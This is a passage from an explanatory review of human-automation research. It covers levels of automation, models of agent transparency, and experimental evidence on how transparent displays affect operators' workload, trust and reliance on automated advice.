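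The haulage company's planning software may be much better than the dispatcher at ordering the stops, while the dispatcher may have heard about an icy bridge. The software should therefore show which routes depend on the bridge and let the dispatcher rule it out. A designer who only asked which level of automation to choose might never think of either feature. But like levels, this approach does not predict how well people will take over after a failure. The company must also still decide whether the software may send a route without approval, which is a question about its level of automation.

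### How Endsley and Wickens defended levels

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The boundary between interpreting and choosing is one useful simplification because it gives the designer two categories to consider instead of ten levels.

Endsley replied to the critics in 2018 in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. As the title suggests, the level of automation is only one aspect of the design. In slides from the same year, Endsley divided the design decision into which functions to automate, how much to automate each one, and when. A military system might fully automate combining sensor data, give only advice on targeting, and change either setting as the situation changes.

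This answers the airlines' objection fairly well, because nobody needs to assign one level to the whole aircraft. It also reduces what the theory can claim. A system with ten functions and five possible levels for each has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations, and no research programme could test more than a few. The levels then describe design choices, but only experiments on the particular system can show how those choices affect its operators.

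Endsley is right that designers have to decide whether a machine will show information, recommend an action, wait for approval or act by itself, whatever they call these options. The critics have a much stronger case against using a position on the scale to predict performance than against using the scale to describe the options.

### Newer evidence from driving

Driving research gives little support to the rule that more automation means less awareness. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point to several experiments in which automation improved awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. Drivers' use of the time freed from steering to watch the road seems to depend partly on their motivation, which a level of automation does not describe.

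Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, found similarly mixed results in the research that led to their meta-analysis. In some experiments, partial automation pushed drivers' workload out of the desirable range, while in others workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not.

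De Winter and colleagues also show that "intermediate" automation can mean quite different arrangements. In traded control, the car and the driver take turns driving, which leaves the driver with long periods of watching. In shared control, both steer at the same time, and the driver stays continuously involved, feeling the car's steering as a force on the wheel.

The three researchers disagreed about whether shared or traded control is better. One argued that shared control could avoid the usual problems of automation, and another that traded control would do more for road safety. They eventually agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. This hypothesis is reasonable, but few studies had compared the two directly. An earlier review that de Winter co-wrote had found that shared control performed only slightly better than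 manual driving.

### What remains of the advice on intermediate levels

The advice to choose a middle level of automation simply because it is in the middle has not held up in either the boxes experiment or the meta-analysis. The airlines' experience also suggests that a complex system may have no single level of automation that could be set to the middle.

A narrower version of the principle is still reasonable. A person who must be ready to take over should keep a real part in choosing actions, and preferably in carrying them out. The laboratory evidence for this is moderate, and there is too little evidence from professionals to confirm or refute it. Designers can start from this version and then test experienced operators with unexpected failures, including faults in the equipment that the automation controls.

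The advice does not apply where nobody has to take over from the automation. If the haulage company can make a lorry wait safely whenever the picker lacks good data, it loses little by letting the picker choose the route. But if the company relies on the dispatcher to spot a bad route in time, the map is the safer purchase, even if the picker has better results in every monthly report.

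## From a design rule to models of agent transparency, 2003 to 2023

A dispatcher can catch an automated planner's bad route only if the planner shows enough information to reveal the problem. In 2003 Endsley and her colleagues addressed this need in one of a list of principles, which called for systems that people can understand and predict. Ten years later, transparency was a research field of its own, funded largely by the US military. The armed forces wanted one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles, so software had to do much of the planning. But operators sometimes doubted the software's actions because they could not tell what state it was in or why it had acted.

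Researchers in this field use "agent" to mean a program or robot that pursues goals and reacts to its surroundings with some independence. The agents in their early studies did not use language models.

### What an agent shows at each level

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model for the US Army Research Laboratory. They defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows, to describe what the agent displays.

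A convoy can illustrate the levels. In experiments with an agent called RoboLeader, people guided simulated robotic vehicles while the agent recommended changes of route. A full display for one such recommendation might look like this:

| Level | What the agent shows | Possible display for the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | The convoy's position and destination, with the proposed detour as a dashed line |
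| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Dense fog on the planned road, and the fuel that each route needs |
| 3 | Its projections and their uncertainty | Arrival 20 to 40 minutes late, with a quarter of the fuel left |

The messages in the experiments were much shorter. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three versions. One gave only the agent's recommendation of a new route. Another added the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and the most detailed also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". A hurried reader could easily mistake "1 hour" for the travel time to the fog.

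Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays added information, so they wanted the agent to calculate projections for the operator and to present information in pictures where possible. In one design they discuss, a map shows several unmanned vehicles that could go to a target. A larger icon means the vehicle can arrive sooner, and a more solid icon means its equipment is better suited to the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

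Uncertainty is harder to display. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend graphics or ranges instead of bare probabilities. For military work, they also suggest presenting the chance of success rather than failure, because people take bigger risks to avoid a loss. A drawback is that the difference between 95% and 99% success is much harder to see than the difference between failing once in 20 missions and once in 100.

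Their levels do not have to build on each other. In an urgent situation, they argue, the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. This saves reading time but removes information that could help the operator catch a mistake. For example, if the system proposes a detour because of fog that has since lifted, an officer who sees only the detour and its arrival time has no particular reason to object. If the display also included the word "fog", the officer could check by looking out of the window.

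Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, so a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less. They also distinguished a case in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. Knowing the agent's reasoning may not help much here, because the operator also needs to know the roads to choose a better plan.

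### The agent's view of the team and the person

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already argued that researchers used the term too narrowly, mostly for explanations of odd behaviour and figures on reliability. Lyons, who worked for the US Air Force's research office, proposed that a robot should convey four kinds of information about itself and its surroundings:

| Lyons's term | What people should learn |
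|---|---|
| Intentional model | Why the robot exists and how it treats people, including whether it may override an order |
| Task model | What it is trying to do now, its progress, its mistakes and how well it can do the task here |
| Analytical model | How it reaches decisions and from what data |
| Environment model | What it knows about terrain, weather, threats and time limits |

Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The delay makes sense if the operator knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if it is supposed to be returning to base, something has probably gone wrong. Understanding the robot's analytical model helps when its data are bad. An operator who knows the robot relies on ground sensors, and hears that someone has tampered with them, can steer it by hand.

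These four categories overlap a good deal with Chen and colleagues' levels, though Lyons says less about projections. Lyons's more distinctive proposal is that the robot should also show what information it has about the people it works with. In the teamwork model, it shows which tasks it has listed as its own, which it has listed as the person's, and its current level of automation. If the robot has wrongly listed a task as the person's, they can correct this before the task goes undone. That would help with the problem Montgomery observed, when students lost track of who was controlling the gauges.

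The remaining part, the human state model, covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. A robot that detects overload might offer to take on more work, as in adaptive automation. It would have the same difficulty measuring workload, but if it displays its estimate, a person who is coping well can at least correct it. Lyons did not test any of these models, and the paper is useful mainly as a list of things a designer might forget.

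### The revision of 2018

By 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues considered the 2014 model insufficient for complex military work. That model described information flowing from the agent to the person, but people often know things the agent does not. In the revised version, the person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and projections, and make clear what each is contributing to a joint task.

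The person also gets what Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions. They can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a projection at any time. Suppose the convoy's agent avoids a bridge because its map marks the bridge as closed, but the officer has heard that engineers have reopened it. The officer tells the agent to ignore the closure, and the agent recalculates the route and arrival time.

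The revised model also describes how the agent's decisions change over time. A new plan changes which constraints matter, and those constraints affect what the agent projects will happen. If events don't match the projection, perhaps because a vehicle gets stuck in mud, the agent makes another plan. A display that was accurate a minute ago may therefore be wrong now, and an officer who has just understood one plan may have to work out a new one.

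Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues studied several systems, including a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot displays its interpretation of what the soldiers are doing, which is a step towards two-way transparency because they can see when that interpretation is wrong. For another system, the researchers suggested a chat box through which the operator could instruct the agent. They noted that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could interpret ordinary language well.

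The case for two-way communication seems strong, but their experiments varied only what the agent told the person. They still planned to test controls for changing the mule's priorities. Corrections also take time, and an operator under fire may be able to read a message but not answer it.

### Endsley's framework of 2023

Endsley instead asked what people need to know when they work with AI. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) divides this into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness covers what people must know to do the job, including the state of the world. Agent awareness covers what they need to know to oversee the AI, and teamwork awareness covers what they need to know to coordinate with it.

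Endsley lists the main requirements in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) adds more detail on teamwork. Together they give the following requirements, with the convoy as an illustration:

| Awareness | What the system must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | The information it has, how it interprets it and what events it expects, with sources, reliability and confidence | An hour-old report of fog, which the agent expects to last until noon |
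| Agent | Its mode, goals and assigned functions, how well it is performing, whether it can handle present and coming conditions, and what it will do next | The agent is choosing routes, its cameras work poorly in fog, and it will turn left at the next junction |
| Teamwork | Who is doing what, how able each is to do it, and how one's work affects the other's | The agent plans the route while the officer watches for threats, and a detour will give the officer a new area to check |

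Chen and colleagues' model mainly helps a person understand the agent. Endsley's framework gives more weight to the situation itself, including the data behind the agent's assessment. The National Academies explain that seeing these data can help people recognise the system's limits and biases. If the screen shows that the agent has no information about ice, an officer who knows the road is icy can tell what the agent has missed.

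Endsley used the 737 MAX as an example of transparency in a 2019 talk. Her slides show a label for MCAS and a warning that the aircraft's angle sensors disagree. The label would help pilots understand what was moving the tail, and the warning would give them a reason to doubt the data MCAS was using. Pilots who saw only the label might still think MCAS was acting correctly.

The National Academies report also includes a model by Endsley and Debra Jones that separates four sources of uncertainty. For the convoy, the weather report may be out of date, the agent may have mistaken smoke for fog, the fog may lift sooner than the agent predicts, and the detour may fail for some other reason. An officer who sees only "80% confidence" can't tell which of these to check.

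The framework's weakness is its length. The task and agent rows alone contain about a dozen items, so an officer with eight vehicles could have nearly a hundred items to follow. A screen that displayed them all would probably be less transparent by Endsley's 2003 standard. The National Academies acknowledge that studies differ widely in what they display, and that researchers need to find out which information is most valuable in real time.

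### Real-time displays and explanations

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, distinguishes transparency from explanation. An explanation often comes after the fact, focuses on why the system did something, and is presented separately from the system's output. Transparency is part of the operator's normal interface and shows in real time what the system is doing, what it will do next and whether it can handle the situation. The National Academies make a similar distinction in a report and call the real-time kind "display transparency". Endsley chaired the committee that wrote the report, so it is not independent support for her view.

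A display helps the officer understand what the agent is doing now, while an explanation mainly improves the officer's mental model, or general idea of how the agent works. After a mission, the officer might learn that the agent treats any weather report less than two hours old as current. The explanation comes too late for that mission, but the officer will know to check the report's age next time.

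Endsley thinks systems that learn will make real-time displays more important. Their developers may update them monthly or even daily, so an operator's training can quickly go out of date. Their behavior is also harder to explain. MYCIN, an early medical program, could list the rules it had followed to reach a conclusion, but a system that has learned from data may have no such rules.

A system's explanations can fail to help. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people easily form very inaccurate ideas of how an AI system works and are reluctant to give them up. An explanation may also be too long to be much use. The National Academies mention the term "soliloquies" for explanations that recite the system's entire reasoning, most of which the listener did not want.

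Displays and explanations can overlap. "Dense Fog ahead" gives a reason, but it also appears in real time and takes a second to read. The National Academies accept that explanations can affect a decision directly if people have time to study them first. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, instead defines transparency as disclosing information and explanation as clarifying it. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, use the levels of situation awareness to decide what explanations should contain, much as Chen and colleagues used them for displays. For a designer, it is useful to consider how much the person can read before they have to act.

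### Miller's case for planning and debriefing

Christopher Miller, who had proposed the playbook with Parasuraman, argued in 2021 that operators in fast military work should often get very little information about an AI system while they are using it. According to the National Academies' summary of his view, they will be too overloaded to review and evaluate what the system is doing, so they should get the information beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

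If the officer oversees eight vehicles and the agent changes each vehicle's plan once a minute, the officer has seven and a half seconds per change, even with nothing else to do. That is too little time for a proper review, however the screen presents the agent's reasons and projections. The 737 MAX crews also faced many alerts at once, which fits Miller's concern.

But a briefing can cover only what people know before the work begins. The officer can learn from it that the agent never uses roads narrower than four metres, but not that a sensor will fail at 10:40. Debriefing can reveal the failure only in time for the next mission. Pilots of the 737 MAX could have learned in training that MCAS existed, but they needed some indication in the cockpit to know that its sensor was giving false readings.

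It would be sensible to teach stable facts in training and show changing ones on the display. Lyons suggested something similar, describing training as a particularly good way to teach people what a robot is for and how it analyses data. Endsley and Miller would still disagree about systems that learn, because fewer facts about them stay the same. If an update changes how the agent chooses roads, a briefing given before the update could be worse than none. The National Academies left the question open and called for research on which information to give before, during and after different kinds of operation.

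### Whether transparency replaces involvement

In the 2003 handbook, transparency appeared alongside advice to keep the operator in control and automate only where necessary, so transparency supported a person who was already making many of the decisions. The newer models often start with an agent that has already made a plan. Chen and colleagues wanted their three levels to help the operator decide whether to intervene, which takes less thought than deciding what to do.

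How much the person decides depends on the system. In the IMPACT project, an agent proposes plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a person reviews them and chooses. This resembles the Rigid System level in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. The robot mule selects its own actions, which is closer to Supervisory Control. Chen and colleagues describe the operator's function as "purely monitoring" as long as the robot acts as the soldiers intend. The same levels of transparency apply to both systems, so a designer can follow the model completely and leave the person almost nothing to decide.

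Agent transparency still arguably extends the earlier principles. Chen and colleagues include directability among its features, along with the ability to compare several solutions by asking "what if". The 2018 revision gives people more influence over the agent's reasoning. An officer who removes a closed bridge from the agent's list of constraints is thinking about the route, not just watching the convoy follow it. But the revised model allows this involvement without requiring it. After the agent has chosen good routes for several weeks, the officer may stop looking for constraints to correct.

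Transparency might also make up for some of the understanding that people lost under automation in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, because a display of the agent's reasoning and projections shows them what the facts mean. But they still receive a conclusion instead of working it out themselves, and Onnasch and colleagues thought people remember their own conclusions better.

Seeing the agent's plan first can also bias the person, as in Layton and colleagues' work on flight planning. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by the same researchers, in which 36% of the participants who saw a poor recommendation before exploring for themselves chose it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hope that two-way communication will reduce such errors. It may, but the finding is at least as good an argument for letting people explore before they see a recommendation, as the older principle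 of involvement suggests.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley warns that even with effective transparency, people who rely on AI may turn their attention elsewhere and miss problems, especially in continuous tasks such as driving. She therefore wants designers to divide the work so that people keep meaningful roles and maintain their expertise. In research on morally sensitive situations, Verhagen found that people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. This is evidence of what people want, and they might still perform poorly when they take over from the agent.

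Some AI systems work too fast for people to take part in each decision. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes people in such cases as working "on-the-loop". They may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves, but nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens, so a designer should not present this arrangement as a way of preventing each mistake. Transparency helps these people notice a pattern of errors, and they mainly decide the limits within which the system may act.

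A convoy usually moves slowly enough to avoid that compromise. Before revealing its own route, the agent could ask the officer to mark roads that seem unsafe. This would take longer, but the officer could then compare their own view with the agent's reasons.

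## What experiments show about transparency, workload, trust and reliance

An officer who can see why an agent recommends a detour should be better at telling a good detour from a bad one. To test this, researchers give people the same agent with different displays. One display may show only the recommendation, another may add the agent's reasons, and a third may also add projections or uncertainty. Some recommendations are wrong, and people decide each time whether to follow the agent.

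Researchers measure separately what share of correct advice people accept and what share of wrong advice they reject. They call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. A single agreement rate would not distinguish accepting correct advice from misuse, because someone who agrees with everything accepts all the correct advice and all the wrong advice.

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the agent, and these ratings can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a haulage company tries two displays for its route planner on 100 routes, of which 75 are good and 25 are bad:

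| | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Good routes accepted, out of 75 | 60 | 72 |
| Bad routes rejected, out of 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Lorries sent down a bad route | 5 | 20 |

With the persuasive display, dispatchers trust the planner more and accept more of its good routes, but they also send four times as many lorries down bad ones. They would make 75 correct decisions by accepting every route without looking, so their checking adds almost nothing with this display. Trust is well calibrated when people trust an agent's good advice and doubt its bad advice, and an average trust rating can't show whether they do.

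### Reasons and uncertainty in a base-defence task

The most cited experiment is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants carried out eight missions with unmanned vehicles using each of three displays. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the alternative was better because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

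*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The fullest also showed the agent's uncertainty, with faded icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Adding the reasons raised acceptance of right advice by 11 percentage points and rejection of wrong advice by 12. Adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2 and 14 points. The table gives the resulting rates. Its last column combines them in the proportion of five right recommendations to three wrong ones:

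| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the agent's preferred plan were right little more often than the 62.5% they would have scored by always choosing it. Seeing the agent's reasons helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Seeing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong advice, perhaps because it showed people where to look for a problem.

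Participants took no longer to decide when the display added the agent's reasons to its plan, with or without information about uncertainty, and neither their ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. They trusted the agent's decisions more when the display included both reasons and uncertainty than when it showed the plan alone. Trust with the display that gave reasons but no uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust with either of the others. Participants' trust in how the agent analysed information stayed about the same across the displays. They found both fuller displays easier to use than the plan alone.

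These are good results, but each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so a gain of 14 percentage points is less than half a mission per person. The information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommended plan was wrong. An agent with a faulty sensor would give faulty reasons too, and people might find its mistakes much harder to catch.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment on defending a base, which also found that people made better decisions and calibrated their trust better when they had more information. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they responded more slowly, probably because they had more to read.

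### What the reviews found

A 2017 review by Bhaskara found only five studies. In them, showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding projections or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. In 2020 Bhaskara and colleagues again reviewed five experiments, reached a similar conclusion and noted a possible increase in workload.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments. In six of these, people responded to an agent's proposals; in five, they supervised an agent and could step in; and in the other six, they only watched. The overall trend favoured transparency. The three researchers considered it promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise, but did not extend this conclusion to people who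 only watch.

The National Academies also cite a 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues, which covered 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. These reviews are not fully independent, because they share experiments. Several of them include Mercado and colleagues' results, for example.

Counting studies also reveals little about how large the benefit is. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) set out to measure it in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites this meta-analysis and the earlier reviews as evidence that more transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or raising their workload.

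A rough estimate of the benefit is d = 0.43, the effect size that Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used to plan their experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. It came from their earlier studies, in which each person used both a simpler and a fuller display. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about two-thirds of people did better with the fuller display and a third did worse. The gain is useful, but a designer could not count on it for any particular operator.

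Most of the evidence comes from people who do not do the job being studied. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. More studies now use experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The 2024 paper lists this among a handful of experiments with experts whose results have generally favoured transparency.

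All 17 experiments compared less information with more, usually by adding each kind of information to the previous ones. They therefore can't show whether showing uncertainty would help without also showing the reasons, or whether people in a hurry would do as well with only the plan and its likely outcome, as Chen and colleagues suggested.

### Workload

Only two of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that workload rose when people had more information to read. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from answers to a question about physical demand, and the researchers attributed it to the amount of text. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

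A display can reduce workload if it shows results that people would otherwise have to calculate. In the 2024 experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of being discovered, then adjust these figures for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one of the vehicles. The fuller display showed the program's adjusted figures as bar graphs, so students could read them instead of working them out. With this display, students reported a lower workload and made correct decisions faster.

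An unchanged workload score does not by itself show that a display is easy to take in, because people can also keep their workload down by ignoring the extra information. Ignoring that information can't fully explain the unchanged workload in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where people made better decisions with it.

The results on speed vary more. People were slower with more information in Stowers and colleagues' experiment and in one of two route-planning experiments that Wright and colleagues reported in 2015. They were no slower in Mercado and colleagues' experiment or in Wright and colleagues' later work with a convoy. The form of the display probably explains some of the difference, since a bar graph is quicker to read than a paragraph.

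A moderate amount of well-presented information therefore seems unlikely to overload people who have time to read it. Students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds per decision and nothing else to do. It is less clear whether this holds for Miller's overloaded operator, who has much less time and several other jobs to do.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft used a similar vehicle task to study time pressure. They reported that more transparency again made people's decisions more accurate without raising their workload.

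The National Academies cite work by Kunze and colleagues (2019), in which showing drivers an automated car's uncertainty increased their workload but also improved how they took over. A designer would probably accept the extra workload for better takeovers, since a driver with too little to do is often the bigger problem.

### Trust

Transparency often but not always raises trust, and the kind of information that raises it has varied between experiments. In Mercado and colleagues' study, trust in the agent's decisions rose significantly only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) had people watch the robot mule that Chen and colleagues studied. Trust was higher when the robot displayed its projected outcomes as well as its reasons, but this advantage was no longer significant when it also displayed uncertainty.

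Higher trust in a robot is a worse result if the robot performs badly, yet some researchers have treated it as a success in itself. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015) reports that people who saw more information about a robot trusted it more, and concludes that such displays are effective for calibrating trust. The trust ratings alone do not support that conclusion.

In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, trust ratings were a poor guide to which display best protected people from bad advice. Their agent sometimes recommended a wrong change of route. People accepted significantly less of the wrong advice when they saw a reason, such as dense fog, than when they saw only the recommendation. When the message also gave the age of the report, most of this benefit disappeared. Yet people trusted the agent most when they saw both the reason and the report's age,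 and least when they saw the reason without the age.

Wright and colleagues noted that the item added in the longest message seemed to create ambiguity. An officer who reads that a report of fog is an hour old has to guess whether the fog is still there, and may find it easier to leave the decision to the agent. Bhaskara takes the experiment as a sign that too much information may overwhelm the operator, but this explanation is less convincing because the longest message added only one short item.

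Explanations can also increase trust for reasons unrelated to their content. The National Academies describe a model by John Lee and Katrina See in which people base trust partly on how an agent makes them feel and partly on whether it resembles something familiar. For example, people may find an agent as credible as a pilot because it talks like one, whatever it says. People can also base trust on following the agent's reasoning, which takes the most time but is the only kind of trust in the model that depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

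The National Academies report cites Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), who found that explanations can lead to over-reliance. According to the report, work by Eiband and colleagues and by Nourani and colleagues in 2019 showed that this can happen even when an explanation gives people no meaningful new information. This is a good reason to include an empty explanation as a comparison when testing a real one. If both make people equally willing to accept advice, the real explanation's content is not what makes them willing.

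### Reliance

Transparency has more reliably helped people accept right advice than reject wrong advice. Most of the evidence for this difference comes from experiments in which people choose between unmanned vehicles with a program's help. Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues, many of them at the University of Western Australia, ran these experiments.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted 94% of correct advice when its transparency was high and 88% when it was medium. Overall, they rejected about the same share of wrong advice at both levels. If three-quarters of the advice is correct, high transparency leads to 4.5 more correct decisions per 100 than medium transparency, all from accepting more of the correct advice.

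The 2024 experiment found the same pattern. Students accepted more of the right advice with the fuller display but did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. The paper concludes that they used the automation more accurately, and also that they became more biased towards agreeing with it. Both can be true, as the usual formulas show:

d′ = z(A) − z(M)

c = −[z(A) + z(M)] ÷ 2

A is the share of right advice that people accept, M is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means that they lean more towards agreeing. If people's acceptance of right advice rises from 88% to 94% while they continue to accept 30% of wrong advice, d′ rises from 1.70 to 2.08 and c moves from −0.33 to −0.52. They discriminate better on average,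 but they still catch 70% of the mistakes, the same share as before.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the job. An online shop that uses a program to choose packaging would benefit from fewer pointless rejections. An aircraft operator that keeps a person in charge mainly to catch rare mistakes would gain very little. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the 2024 paper also cites, people even rejected a smaller share of wrong advice when transparency was higher.

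It is not obvious why students failed to catch more mistakes, since the fuller display revealed them. If the program failed to account for rain on one vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map, so a student who compared the two could see the error. But the graph also put a green border around whichever vehicle the program rated better on each measure. After a mistake, the border could be around the wrong vehicle, so the error looked as tidy as a correct result.

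This may partly explain why Mercado and colleagues found that transparency helped people reject wrong advice. Their display gave accurate information, which people had to combine with what they learned from other sources. In the 2024 task, the agent's reasons contained the mistake. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test. Still, it suggests that a display should let people check the agent's inputs against the actual situation, as Endsley recommends, and not just follow its reasoning to the same wrong answer.

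Seeing the agent's confidence might help people decide when such a check is worthwhile. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. It was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice and took longer to decide. Overall, they did no better than students who never saw the program's confidence.

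Pilots had benefited from confidence information in a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter on ice forming on aircraft. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who did the opposite would have been right 75% of the time. When advice is right 60% of the time, someone with no other information should still accept it. A confidence label thus helps most when it separates good advice from bad sharply enough to change the decision. Otherwise people have to investigate each case, and the label did not make students any more successful at that.

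The stakes may affect how carefully people check automated advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied the risk of the decision and the transparency of the advice, and measured how often people verified the advice. More experiments should measure verification, because acceptance rates alone can't distinguish someone who checked the advice and agreed from someone who agreed without checking.

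### Whether transparency can make up for lost involvement

In the experiments on advice, people have to make a decision every minute or so, so they have a regular reason to look at the display. Someone who has watched a reliable system for hours has much less reason to look at it. Transparency can replace involvement only if it also helps people in that position.

Skraaning and Jamieson came close to comparing the two situations in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear control room simulator. In two of them, the operators ran the plant themselves with the help of many separate automatic devices. The more transparent displays showed each device's activity next to the equipment it controlled, and in the second experiment a voice also reported what the automation was doing.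 According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators found the task less complex with more transparency. This component-level transparency also helped them respond faster to faults, detect more deviations and achieve more of their goals.

In the third experiment, one automatic agent started up the whole plant while the operators watched and stepped in when it was interrupted. Extra displays showed the agent's past, current and planned actions. These displays did not clearly help the operators deal with faults. With the displays, the operators also detected fewer deviations and verified less of the plant information.

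One would expect this if transparency mainly helps people who are already doing part of the work. An operator adjusting a valve can use information about the valve's controller, while an operator watching an agent may follow its list of actions and stop checking the plant. But the third experiment also put the information on separate screens, whereas the earlier ones built it into displays the operators were already using. The poor result may come at least partly from where the information was shown.

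Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment with the robot mule gives some support to the opposite view. Participants only watched the robot and looked out for targets, and the researchers measured their situation awareness with SAGAT-style questions. People whose display included projections answered questions about what would happen next better than those without projections. They also answered questions about the robot's reasoning better than people who saw the reasons without projections, though not significantly better than those who saw neither.

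However, the questions were about the robot's status, reasoning and projected outcomes, and the fuller displays showed much of this information. People could therefore answer correctly by reading the display, even if they couldn't have spotted a mistake in the robot's reasoning or taken over from it. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), another experiment in which people supervised a robot in a simulated city, found no improvement in situation awareness.

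Gegoff and colleagues found that, with the fuller display, people rejected wrong advice less often when the program was more reliable. The researchers suggested that people may not have examined the information carefully enough when they expected the advice to be right. This is Endsley's automation conundrum on a small scale, and it arose even though the display was transparent and every mission required a decision.

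*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that the benefit of transparency may depend on how well a person can control their attention. If so, transparency may be least helpful to operators whose minds are most likely to wander. The paper also suggests that attention control could matter for choosing and training operators as well as for designing displays.

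One response is to let operators decide how much information they see. In a 2025 paper, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues compared this arrangement with fixed displays and examined what makes people choose more information. Letting operators choose could spare them unnecessary reading, but those who wrongly trust the agent may see no need to ask for its reasons, which might have changed their minds.

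Giving people a part in the work may do more to keep their trust in line with the agent's performance. Verhagen varied how much people and agents depended on each other in simulated tasks, and found first evidence that acting jointly helps people calibrate their trust. A person lifting a heavy object with a robot notices immediately if the robot lets go, whereas a report on the robot's performance helps only if the person remembers to read it and believes it.

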